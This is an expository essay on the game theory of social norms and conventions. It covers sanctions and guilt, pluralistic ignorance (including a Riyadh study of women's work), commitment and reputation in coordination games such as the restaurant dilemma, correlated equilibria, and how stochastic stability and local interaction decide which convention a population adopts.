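Guilt is only one source of *k*. Sam could also shout at Nora for leaving a mess after he has cleaned. If he does this half the time, and each time lowers her payoff by 4, her expected loss is 2 and her threshold is 1/2 as before. She may also expect him to be pleased when she cleans, and want to please him. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri gave three reasons for complying: fear, the wish to please, and accepting other people's expectations as reasonable. She needed the third because the first two don't explain why people leave tips at motorway diners to which they will never return.

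If a landlord fined everyone who left a mess, any fine above 1 would make Nora better off cleaning whether or not Sam cleaned, so her expectations of him would stop mattering. Bicchieri (1990), in *Norms of Cooperation*, did not regard such rules as social norms, because the sanction is a decisive reason to obey them whatever others do. Informal sanctions usually depend more on what others do. In her example, a community of truth-tellers meets one habitual liar with hostility and may drive him out, but if a large group of liars moves in, the norm of truth-telling probably disappears.

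The simplest sanction is to stop cooperating. Suppose that Nora and Sam feel no guilt and have a probability *d* each week of sharing the kitchen for another. Each cleans until the other fails to, and then never cleans again. Cleaning gives Nora 2 a week for as long as they share the kitchen. Leaving the mess gives her 3 this week and 1 in every later week. Cleaning is at least as good when 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. So flatmates who will probably go on living together can keep a kitchen clean out of self-interest alone, as long as each expects that leaving a mess will make the other stop cleaning for good.

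This doesn't help with a stranger who jumps a queue. Somebody has to tell him off, and that person risks a row while everyone behind her benefits. Economists call this a second-order public goods problem, because each person would rather leave the punishing to others.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated agents whose boldness in breaking a norm and vengefulness towards those who broke it could change. Because punishing others also hurt the punisher, the agents ended up constantly breaking the norm and never punishing. When Axelrod added a "meta-norm", under which agents also punished those who had failed to punish, the agents lost their boldness and became very vengeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the meta-norm raises the same problem, since someone must now enforce it too.

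The regress may stop if people expect others to join them in punishing. Suppose two strangers see a man push into the queue. Someone who complains alone gets a payoff of −3, because the man may turn on her, but if both complain, each gets −0.5. Someone who stays silent gets 0 if the other does too, and −1 from embarrassment if the other speaks up. Each does best to complain if the other will and to keep quiet otherwise, so this is another coordination game. Complaining is the better choice only if the probability that the other person will complain is above 6/7. This threshold is high, so two people who would both happily join in may well say nothing. But once each expects the other to complain, they don't need a third level of punishment to keep them complaining.

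People pay to punish others in laboratory experiments. Reuben and Riedl (2013) studied groups that could contribute to a common fund. Without punishment, every group converged on contributing nothing, but many groups sustained contributions when punishment was possible. Chavez and Bicchieri (2013) let outsiders alter the payoffs after an ultimatum game. The outsiders tended to compensate victims of unfair offers rather than punish the people who made them, but they punished when compensation wasn't possible.

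Punishment can also do harm. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao found that weak punishment combined with information about what people approve of made participants more likely to reciprocate, but only when reciprocating cost fairly little. When it cost more, punishment combined with general information about how many others complied could make behaviour worse. Further experiments suggested that some participants saw the punishment as unjustified. Adding a sanction to guilt may therefore increase the total deterrent by less than the sanction itself, or even reduce it.

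### Norms that most people dislike

In this theory, people can follow a norm without liking it. Bicchieri's 1990 example is the Sicilian code under which a man who had "dishonoured" another's daughter had to marry her or die. People could think the code unjust and useless, and even know that their neighbours thought so too, but nobody wanted to be the first to defy it openly.

People often don't know what their neighbours think of a norm. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, everyone would gain 30 by dropping a custom and lose 1 for each neighbour who disapproves. Only 20 villagers believe in the custom, so the other 80 would each do better to drop it. But they see everybody following it and assume that most people believe in it. A villager who thinks that 60 neighbours would disapprove keeps to the custom, and her neighbours, who can't see that she complies out of fear, count her among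 its supporters.

Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Bicchieri suggested that it may explain why women who dislike wearing a veil keep wearing one, with each taking the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but on average they guessed that half of other landlords would.

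Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what happens when people learn what others actually think. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. The men came in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

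Half of the men then learned the true number. At the end of the session, all of them could choose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of the men who had learned the number chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21 per cent to about 33 per cent. The information had no effect on the other men.

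Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who hadn't received the information, 6 per cent said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1 per cent that they had been to an interview. Among those who had received it, the figures were 16 and 6 per cent. More of the wives in this second group also seemed to have jobs, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was more than chance.

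The researchers also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring about 300 women to conduct interviews for a day. The women could work by telephone from home or earn 20 per cent more interviewing people in shopping malls. Of those who received no information, 18 per cent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

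The men might have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and his co-authors gave some respondents in the national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. By comparing the answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work, they could estimate support for it without knowing any individual's view. The estimate was 80 per cent, almost the same as when they asked directly. They couldn't rule out that the information changed some men's own opinions, since they didn't ask again afterwards. But it had the same effect on men who had supported women's work from the start.

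A later survey of male and female students at King Saud University, described in *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, found largely the same underestimation, but the patterns differed markedly when the questions were about how mothers' work affects the family. The survey supports the claim that people misjudge each other on this issue, but it did not retest whether correcting them changes behaviour.

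The men in Riyadh learned only what others approved of, and many acted on it, even though just 4 per cent of young married men in a national survey had a wife working outside the home. Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators, by contrast, ignored information about approval when it conflicted with what people did. The likeliest explanation is that the dictators had to give up money to do what others approved of, whereas most of the Saudi men already favoured women working outside the home. Learning that few people would disapprove can be enough to release someone from a norm he dislikes, but news of widespread approval may not be enough to make him follow one that costs him money.

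The women choosing between telephones and malls could act on the survey figure without knowing whether anyone else had seen it. Such private information might not be enough where people enforce a norm they dislike because they fear being blamed for not enforcing it. A woman could then learn that most of her neighbours disliked the norm and still expect them to punish her. For such a norm to collapse, the neighbours would also have to learn that nobody expected them to punish, and a public announcement would convey this better than a private message.

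### Whether self-interest can produce an "ought"

A trader on a stock exchange who invents her own hand signals will fail to buy her shares. Her colleagues may think her foolish, but they won't think she has wronged them, whereas people in a queue think a man who pushes in has wronged them. Both did something they "ought" not to have done, but in the trader's case the word means only that it was a bad way to get what she wanted.

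The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor have argued that a theory built on self-interest can explain only why people ought to follow a convention for their own benefit. If I follow a convention because it serves my purposes, breaking it is a mistake, but it isn't clear why anyone else would have standing to complain. Gilbert thinks people who share a convention have that standing because of their joint commitment. Marmor stresses that conventions are rules, which people treat as reasons for acting. He adds that some conventions, such as the rules of chess, don't solve any coordination problem that existed before people adopted them.

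Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. He based the obligation to follow them on the common opinion that one ought, other things being equal, to do what others want and reasonably expect. This is a general moral opinion that applies to much besides conventions, so he was not deriving obligation from self-interest alone. Robert Sugden gave a more psychological explanation of how a practice that began as a convenience can come to feel like a duty. People resent those who frustrate expectations they have come to rely on, and most of us have a natural aversion to acting against what others want and expect.

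Bicchieri objected that this aversion is strong among friends and family but weak among strangers, where norms matter most. Sugden could answer that a weak aversion is enough when complying requires little sacrifice, as in most queues. Bicchieri thinks people feel obliged when they regard others' expectations as legitimate. For example, a man whom everyone lies to won't feel guilty for lying back, even if he learns that they expect honesty from him. Her account describes guilt well but leaves the "ought" unexplained, because calling an expectation legitimate already means that people ought to meet it.

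No arrangement of payoffs produces an obligation, and Gilbert and Marmor's argument on this point is hard to rebut. Nora's *k* is an assumption of the game, and the algebra shows only how large it must be to change what she does. Lewis and Sugden can fairly reply that they wanted to explain why people *think* they have obligations, not to show that they do.

Gilbert's alternative also has difficulty with unpopular norms. If most of the villagers privately want the custom to end, it is odd to say that they owe it to each other to continue. She could answer that a joint commitment depends on what people have openly shown they are ready to do, whatever they feel in private. But then the villagers can owe each other compliance with a rule that hardly any of them wants.

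## How commitment settles which convention is followed

If Nora and Sam feel guilty enough about leaving a mess, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, but guilt doesn't determine which one they end up in. If each cleans exactly when the other does, they could both clean or both leave the mess. The two drivers on the unmarked road have the same problem. It is sensible for either driver to keep to the side the other keeps to, but if both follow that rule, they could end up on the left or on the right.

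Two drivers could also fail to match at all. Suppose one starts on the left and the other on the right, and every second each moves to the side where the other just was. They keep swapping sides and are still mismatched when they meet. People in narrow corridors sometimes get stuck in much the same way, because both are equally willing to adapt.

One driver can solve the coordination problem by no longer adapting to the other. If the first driver keeps right and the second can see that she will stay there, his only best response is to keep right too. She has made a commitment, which means she has visibly and credibly bound herself to an action, whatever the others do. His estimate of the probability that she will keep right is now close to 1, well above his conformity threshold of one half.

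Committing to a convention leads another person to follow it only if that person wants to match. Once Nora convinces Sam that she will always clean, he will clean too if not cleaning would make him feel guilty enough. Otherwise he will always leave his dishes for her.

People can also commit to following whatever norm is in force. A considerate traveller does this, and it works well wherever the locals already have a custom. But if two such travellers meet on an empty road in a country with no traffic rules, each waits to learn a custom that the two of them would have to start. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling wrote that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of *reaction*. Following the local norm is also a course of reaction, so somebody else has to act first.

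### Two diners who want different conventions

Drivers don't care which side they use, but people often do care which convention wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Call the diners Maya and Tom. Both would rather eat together than apart, but Maya prefers Luigi's and Tom prefers Fabio's. With Maya's payoff first, the game looks like this:

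| | Tom goes to Luigi's | Tom goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Maya goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. Tom should go to Luigi's only if he thinks the chance of finding Maya there is at least 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. Maya needs only a 1/3 chance of finding him there.

In a third equilibrium, Maya and Tom choose at random and independently. Maya goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3, and Tom with probability 1/3. Maya's expected payoff is then 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 at Luigi's and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 at Fabio's, so she can't gain by changing her probabilities. The same is true of Tom. They meet at Luigi's with probability 2/9 and at Fabio's with probability 2/9, so they miss each other five times out of nine. This equilibrium is fair, but each would do better if they always met at the other's favorite restaurant, which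 would give a payoff of 1 instead of 2/3.

Now suppose Maya messages Tom that she is already sitting in Luigi's, then switches off her phone. Tom can get 1 by joining her or nothing by going to Fabio's, so he joins her and she gets 2. He would have preferred to send such a message himself, but he still gets more from her commitment than the 2/3 he could expect if they both chose at random. If each is already sitting in their own favourite restaurant with the phone off, both get nothing.

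They could instead toss a coin together, and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. They would then always meet, and each would get 2 half the time and 1 the other half.

| How they choose | Maya's average payoff | Tom's average payoff | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each randomises independently | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| They share one coin toss | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Only Maya commits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
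| Only Tom commits | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each commits to their own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Letting a signal decide

The coin toss is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, each person receives a signal suggesting an action, and nobody who has received their suggestion can gain by ignoring it while the others follow theirs. When the coin lands heads, Tom would rather be going to Fabio's. But he expects Maya to go to Luigi's, so he gets 1 by following the coin and nothing by ignoring it. Each of them now has a single best response, as they would if one of them had made a commitment, but they haven't had to race to commit first.

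Traffic lights work the same way. A driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to go, so she does best to stop. A driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop, so she does best to go. It would work just as well if everyone stopped on green and went on red.

In *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, Vanderschraaf (1995) argued that conventions are a kind of correlated equilibrium. His definition also requires that every agent want his intended action to be common knowledge, which he called the "public intentions criterion". It covers rules that tell people to do different things depending on a signal, many of which aren't Nash equilibria of the game without the signal. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has also argued for treating conventions as correlated equilibria.

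A crossing game from Puelma Touzel's *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* shows what the criterion excludes. The paper uses the game to explain norms to researchers who work on learning agents. Two drivers can each stop or go. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get nothing. Each driver sees only their own light. Both lights are red a third of the time. Otherwise, one is red and the other green, and each driver is equally likely to get the green.

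A driver who sees red thinks the other driver is equally likely to see red or green. Stopping gives her (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average, and going gives her 3.5/2 = 1.75, so she stops. A driver who sees green knows the other sees red, so she goes, which gives her 3.5 instead of the 3 she would get by stopping. Both therefore follow their lights, and each averages 2.5. Under ordinary lights, where exactly one driver has green, each would average only 2.25.

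But the driver who sees red doesn't want her intention to become known. If the other driver learned that she was going to stop, he would go whatever his own light showed, and she would be sure to get only 1. This arrangement is therefore a correlated equilibrium but not a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense. It would stop being an equilibrium if both lights were red more than half the time, because a driver who saw red could then be confident enough that the other would stop, and would do better to go.

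Skyrms describes a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which people would agree to follow a signal before receiving it but might want to disobey it afterwards. He calls the result a "quasi-convention". It lacks the usual stability of a convention, and people could keep to it only if they had committed to it in advance.

Vanderschraaf thought his theory helped explain why conventions are stable, but that explaining how they emerge would require a further theory of how people come to select one equilibrium. Maya and Tom have to settle that heads means Luigi's before the coin can help them, and each has to expect the other to pay attention to the coin. This second coordination problem is easier because neither minds which side stands for which restaurant.

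### When the two must act differently

Lewis's example of the dropped telephone call creates a different difficulty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each person would rather be called back than pay for the call, but would rather pay than not talk. If both call back, both hear a busy signal.

| | Second person calls | Second person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First person calls** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
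| **First person waits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two people who always reason in exactly the same way from the same information will always match in the driving game, even without commitment or precedent, because whatever leads one to keep left also leads the other to keep left. The same similarity guarantees failure in the telephone game, where one person has to call while the other waits. If one concludes that she should call, so does the other, and if one decides to wait, they both wait.

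Two people whose call has been cut off can end up making different choices if each decides at random whether to call or wait. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each calls with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3 from either choice, and they get through 4/9 of the time. They would do a little better if each tossed a fair coin, getting through half the time with an average payoff of 3/4. But this isn't stable unless they have committed to following the coins, because someone who expects the other to toss a fair coin gets 1 on average by waiting and only 1/2 by calling. If they keep tossing fair coins after each failure, the chance that they are still cut off after five attempts is 1 in 32.

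A label that tells the two people apart works faster. Lewis's rule distinguishes them by who placed the original call. They could use age or alphabetical order instead, provided both know who comes first. A commitment can also supply the label, as when one says at the start of the conversation, "If we get cut off, I'll call you."

Labels matter even more when people are competing for something. Myerson analysed a game in which two people each choose whether to claim an object worth 99 or defer. A lone claimant gets the object, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. Without a label, in one equilibrium each claims the object with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98 per cent of the time and on average neither gains anything. If they both accept that the object belongs to one of them, that person claims it, the other defers, and they don't fight.

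Sugden proposed that possession could serve as the label, so that whoever holds the object fights for it and the other yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as an equilibrium of a game in which a fight gives each person 1/2 and yielding to a fighter gives 0. But with those payoffs the person without the object does better by fighting too, so the rule is stable only if a fight is worse than yielding, as in Myerson's version.

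### What makes a commitment work

Schelling described commitment as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this, so she won't believe him if he says that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, she has to accept his price.

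The bet fails if the seller never learns of it. It may also fail if she can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer. Collins makes the same two points about the game of chicken in *Strategic moves and commitment*. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can commit herself by removing her steering wheel, but only if the other driver sees her do it and she can't put it back.

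The timing of a commitment also matters. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. If people bargain by letter, however, one may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions. Schelling noted that it can then help to be unreachable, as long as the other person knows it. Maya gained an advantage by switching off her phone, because Tom could no longer hope to change her mind by claiming that he was already at Fabio's.

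She doesn't need a contract, because her commitment is easier to keep than the buyer's. If Tom believes her and heads to Luigi's, her payoff is 2 there and nothing anywhere else, so she has no reason to break her word. The hard part is convincing him that she would stay at Luigi's even if he threatened not to come.

Schelling thought that the power to commit oneself is equivalent to having the first move. Economists study this advantage in leader-follower games, often called Stackelberg games after the economist who first analysed them in 1934. The leader chooses an action, and the follower sees it and makes the best response. The Stackelberg action is the action the leader would most like to commit to, given how the follower will respond, which for Maya is going to Luigi's.

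Leaders can also gain by committing to something they would otherwise be tempted to abandon. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives an example in which a firm chooses between high and low effort while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The customer wants the expensive product only if the firm makes a high effort. If he buys the expensive product, the firm gets 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. If he buys the cheap one, it gets 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. Low effort always gives the firm 1 more, so if they choose at the same time, the customer expects low effort and buys the cheap product, and the firm gets 1. If the firm could visibly commit to high effort first, the customer would buy the expensive product and the firm would get 2. But once he had bought it, the firm would want to cut its effort, so its commitment has to hold despite a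 temptation that Maya never faces.

### A reputation for being committed

Maya may be unable to prove in advance where she will go, but she can go to Luigi's every time until people expect it. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that this can work almost as well as proof. In their model, one long-run player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once, having seen all previous play.

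Suppose Maya has dinner with a different colleague every week. They all have Tom's preferences and know where she went in earlier weeks. At the start they think there is a 1 per cent chance that she is the kind of person who goes to Luigi's whatever anyone else does. Otherwise she is an ordinary person who goes wherever she expects to do best.

Let *q* be the probability that this week's colleague assigns to finding Maya at Luigi's, and let *m* be the probability he assigns to her being committed. He goes there if *q* is at least 2/3. If she turns up at Luigi's, the next colleague should raise *m* to *m*/*q*. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, because a committed Maya was certain to be there, while the overall probability was only *q*.

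In any week when her colleague is unconvinced, *q* is below 2/3, so *m* grows by a factor of more than 3/2. After eleven such weeks, it has grown from 0.01 to more than 0.01 × (3/2)¹¹, or about 0.86. A twelfth would push it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. So if Maya always goes to Luigi's, at most 11 colleagues can be unconvinced, and the rest join her.

*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general limit. If the initial probability of commitment is *μ* and the threshold is *t*, at most log *μ* / log *t* opponents are unconvinced. In Maya's case this is 11.36, which means at most 11 dinners. The limit rises slowly as commitment becomes less plausible. It is 17 if her colleagues' initial probability is one in a thousand, and 34 if it is one in a million. If they are certain that she isn't committed, the argument gives no limit.

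The weeks when colleagues are unconvinced needn't all come at the beginning, and the colleagues may never conclude that Maya is committed. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that they only have to be convinced that she will keep taking the same action. A colleague might think that even an ordinary Maya would go to Luigi's to protect her reputation. He would then learn little from finding her there about whether she is committed, but he would have gone to Luigi's anyway.

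Maya needs some patience for this to be worthwhile. As with the flatmates, let *d* be the probability each week that the dinners continue for another week. In the worst case, she eats alone for the first eleven weeks and gets 2 in every week after that. If each week is weighted by the chance that it happens, her average payoff is at least 2*d*¹¹. Eating at Fabio's every week would bring her 1, so insisting on Luigi's is sure to be at least as good if *d* is about 0.94 or higher. At 0.99 she is guaranteed an average of at least 1.79, and as *d* approaches 1, the guarantee approaches the 2 she would get from an open commitment.

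The firm in Mailath's example can build a reputation for high effort in the same way, but may not keep it. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that if customers see only imperfect evidence of effort, such as whether a meal was good, they must eventually learn that an ordinary firm isn't committed. The firm does best to cut its effort occasionally, and over time its customers notice. This result applies only to commitments that the player would be tempted to break in a single round. Maya has no such temptation, because eating at Luigi's with a colleague who expects her there is already an equilibrium. A reputation for following a particular convention should therefore last longer than a reputation for high effort.

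### Partners who can hold out

The argument depends on each colleague eating with Maya only once. A colleague who won't see her again has no reason to go to Fabio's just to teach her a lesson. But if Maya has dinner with Tom every week, he does have a reason, because he can try to build a reputation for always going to Fabio's. They can't both get their way, and Wolitzky suggests that their dinners would naturally resemble a war of attrition, in which both eat alone until one gives in.

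*Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a guarantee for a committed player that doesn't require short-lived opponents, but the guarantee is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's. The restaurant game suggests why it is lower. Tom can secure an average of 2/3 by randomising, so he won't accept less. If Maya is always at Luigi's, he gets 2/3 only by joining her at least two thirds of the time, which gives her at least 4/3. If she is much more patient than he is, she can count on roughly 4/3, but not on the 2 she would get if he always joined her.

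Reputation can fail even when two people want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas about a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose a certain option and nothing otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to that option. If both are patient enough and the chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both average almost nothing. Patience makes each player willing to persist longer to convince the other, but also willing to wait longer before being convinced. A player may also suspect that if he changes his behaviour, his apparently committed partner will change hers and punish him.

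This shows only that the reputation argument can fail between two patient people. Wolitzky notes that it holds if one player is much more patient than the other, if the players observe each other with the right kind of noise, or if their strategies depend on only a limited stretch of the past. Real people usually meet at least the last condition.

### Rival commitments and bad conventions

Giving everyone the power to commit can make everyone worse off. Suppose Maya and Tom will toss a coin if neither has made a commitment, but beforehand each can secretly and irrevocably book a table at their own favourite restaurant. If only one of them books, the other finds out in time to join them. If both book, they eat apart. Each does best to book if they expect the other not to, which gives them 2 instead of 3/2, and not to book if they expect the other to, which gives them 1 instead of 0. They therefore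 have the same kind of problem as before, but now over who commits. In the equilibrium where each books at random, each does so with probability 1/3 and averages 4/3, less than the 3/2 they would average by tossing the coin if neither could commit.

Maya's commitment benefits her, but in other games the person who commits is worse off. Myerson imagined an island where people meet in pairs every day and can be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the other gets 40. If everyone on the island is aggressive and one person becomes friendly, her payoff falls from 20 to 0, while the person she meets gets 40 instead of 20. Myerson concluded that only someone the islanders accept as an authority or leader can change what they expect of each other.

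This may be too pessimistic if people's past behaviour is public. The threshold for being friendly on this island is 2/3, the same as Tom's threshold for going to Luigi's. If the islanders know the reformer's record and begin with a 1 per cent suspicion that she will always be friendly, at most 11 of the people she meets will be unconvinced. She loses at most 220 on those days and gains 30 on every other day, so 8 friendly meetings make up the loss. If they don't know her record, she may lose 20 every day indefinitely. Even with a public record, she changes only how people treat her, and two other islanders who meet will still be aggressive. Changing the whole island would take a leader or a large enough committed minority. People may also exploit a commitment to be accommodating if they have no reason to return the favour, as when drivers push in front of a car that always yields.

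Myerson pointed out that a leader's plan has to be an equilibrium, because otherwise somebody will gain by departing from it and the leader's appeals will fail. But it needn't be a good equilibrium. Suppose two people get 3 each by matching on A and 2 each by matching on B. If one of them is committed to B, the other's best response is B. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee concerns only the long-run player's payoff. For example, each colleague who joins Maya at Luigi's gets 1, but would have got 2 if she had been willing to go to Fabio's.

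A commitment is more credible when it can't be reversed, but a mistaken one is then hard to correct. Schelling observed that someone who backs down may reveal that the commitment was never real, and will find it harder to convince people next time. Someone who can't back down is in trouble if circumstances change. A Swede who had bound herself to always driving on the left would have helped to settle which side to use on an unmarked road, but she would have been a danger to everyone on 3 September 1967, when Sweden switched to driving on the right. A driver committed only to following the convention in force would have switched with everyone else.

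## How populations adopt, keep and abandon conventions

The reformer on Myerson's island can change how others treat her, but not how they treat each other. A whole population shares a convention. Its members have each learned from different encounters, and most of them may never meet the reformer. Since about 1990, Young and other economists have studied how conventions form and change under these conditions, using a branch of game theory that allows for chance and mistakes.

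People in Young's model know little about society at large. The model repeats these steps:

1. Chance brings two people together to play a coordination game.
2. Each finds out what a random sample of people did in recent rounds. Nobody remembers anything older.
3. Each usually gives the best response to the sample, which means the action that would have paid most on average against the people in it.
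4. With a small probability, someone picks an action at random instead, perhaps out of inattention or curiosity.
5. Their actions go into the record that later players will sample.

Without the errors in step 4, a population that had settled on keeping left would do so forever, because every sample would contain only people who kept left. But errors may lead several drivers to keep right at around the same time. If enough later drivers sample them, keeping right becomes the best response, and the convention can flip. Any convention can flip this way, but some take more errors to flip than others, and the difference matters more as errors become rarer. A stochastically stable state is one in which the process spends nearly all its time when errors are rare.

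### Why a worse convention can last

Rousseau's stag hunt shows which conventions are hard to change. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is worth 4*p* if the other hunter hunts stag with probability *p*, so it is the better choice only if *p* is at least 3/4. The conformity threshold for hunting hare is therefore 1/4. In a two-option game, economists call the convention with the lower threshold risk-dominant, because it is safer for someone who is unsure what others will do. Hunting hare is risk-dominant here, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

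Suppose 100 hunters choose again every day. Each gives the best response to what the others did the day before, but has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 of them must hunt stag by mistake on the same day before stag becomes the better choice. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice. There are as many ways to pick 75 people out of 100 as to pick 25, so the first event is less likely only because it needs 50 more mistakes. Each extra mistake makes it 19 times less likely, which gives a factor of 19⁵⁰, a number with 64 digits. In the long run, the hunters hunt hare almost all the time and get 3 each, instead of the 4 they would get if they all hunted stag.

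The risk-dominant convention can also be the better one. If matching on A gives each agent a payoff of 3, matching on B gives each 2 and a mismatch gives both zero, A is both better and risk-dominant. In the long run, the population is then more likely to follow A, the convention everybody prefers.

In two models of patient players, Blume (1995) found that patience didn't lead to the better convention, even though patient hunters could put up with some bad days while others caught on. With enough patience, a population could end up at the risk-dominant convention from any starting point.

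The prediction is more sensitive to how errors happen. In 1996, James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that if people make mistakes much more often under some conventions than under others, any convention can be the stochastically stable one. Suppose hare hunters err with probability *e* and stag hunters, who pay closer attention, err with probability *e*⁴. The 25 mistakes needed to abandon the stag are then as unlikely as 100 mistakes by hare hunters. Abandoning the hare takes only 75, so hunting stag becomes the stochastically stable convention. The theory therefore needs some account of why people make mistakes.

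### When costly mistakes are rarer

One reasonable assumption is that people make a mistake less often when it would hurt them more. The logit rule expresses this. If *U*(*x*) is the payoff someone expects from action *x*, the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*x*) = *e*^(*βU*(*x*)) / Σ *e*^(*βU*(*y*)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and the sum runs over all the available actions *y*. The number *β* measures how closely people attend to payoffs. At 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they give the best response more and more reliably.

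A hunter who goes after hares while everyone else hunts stag earns 1 less than by hunting stag, and one who goes after the stag while everyone else hunts hare earns 3 less than by hunting hare. With *β* equal to 2, the first mistake has a probability of about 12 per cent and the second about 0.25 per cent. So leaving the stag convention takes fewer mistakes than leaving the hare convention, and each of them is also more likely.

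Young gives an exact formula for the long run when the game has a potential. This is a single function *ρ* that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action. In the stag hunt, *ρ* can be 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. If one of two stag hunters switches to hare, her payoff falls from 4 to 3, and *ρ* falls from 1 to 0. If the other then joins her, his payoff rises from 0 to 3, as does *ρ*. When people revise their choices one at a time by the logit rule, the share of time they spend in a state *s* approaches

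*μ*(*s*) = *e*^(*βρ*(*s*)) / Σ *e*^(*βρ*(*s′*)),

where the sum runs over all possible states *s′*. For two hunters with *β* equal to 1, this works out at 81 per cent of the time with both hunting hare, 11 per cent with both hunting stag and 8 per cent mismatched. With *β* equal to 2, they both hunt hare 98 per cent of the time. In a larger population, the potential is a sum over all pairs, weighted by how much each pair's interactions matter. The stochastically stable states are the ones with the highest potential, and in any symmetric game with two options that means everyone following the risk-dominant convention.

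### How long the long run takes

A village of 100 stag hunters switches to hare when at least 25 of them make a mistake on the same day, which happens about once in 55 billion days, or 150 million years. The theory is correct that the village will hunt hare most of the time in the long run, but this is useless for forecasting what it will hunt next year.

Small groups change much faster. In a group of ten, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end the stag convention, which happens about once in 87 days. Ending the hare convention takes eight, which happens about once in 600 million days.

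The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that a large population can also change quickly if people mostly deal with their neighbours. If the 100 hunters form a ring and each hunts with one of their two neighbours, some pair of neighbours will both hunt hare by mistake on about one day in five. The person on either side of the pair then has one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag. Hunting stag is now worth 2 on average to them, so they switch to hare. Their own neighbours switch the next day, and hare hunting reaches the whole ring in 49 days even if nobody else errs.

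The stag convention can't spread in this way. A stag hunter at the edge of a group has one neighbour who hunts hare, so she would do better to switch to hare, and the group shrinks.

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out when a practice that begins with a finite group can spread through an infinite population. Spreading is easiest when people's local connections are fairly uniform and the number of people within *k* steps of someone doesn't grow exponentially with *k*. A ring meets both conditions. If everyone instead has five contacts who don't know each other, each of whom has four further contacts, and so on, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting contact sees only a fifth of her contacts hunting hare. That is below the threshold of 1/4, so she keeps hunting stag, and hare hunting stops spreading even though people are better connected than on the ring.

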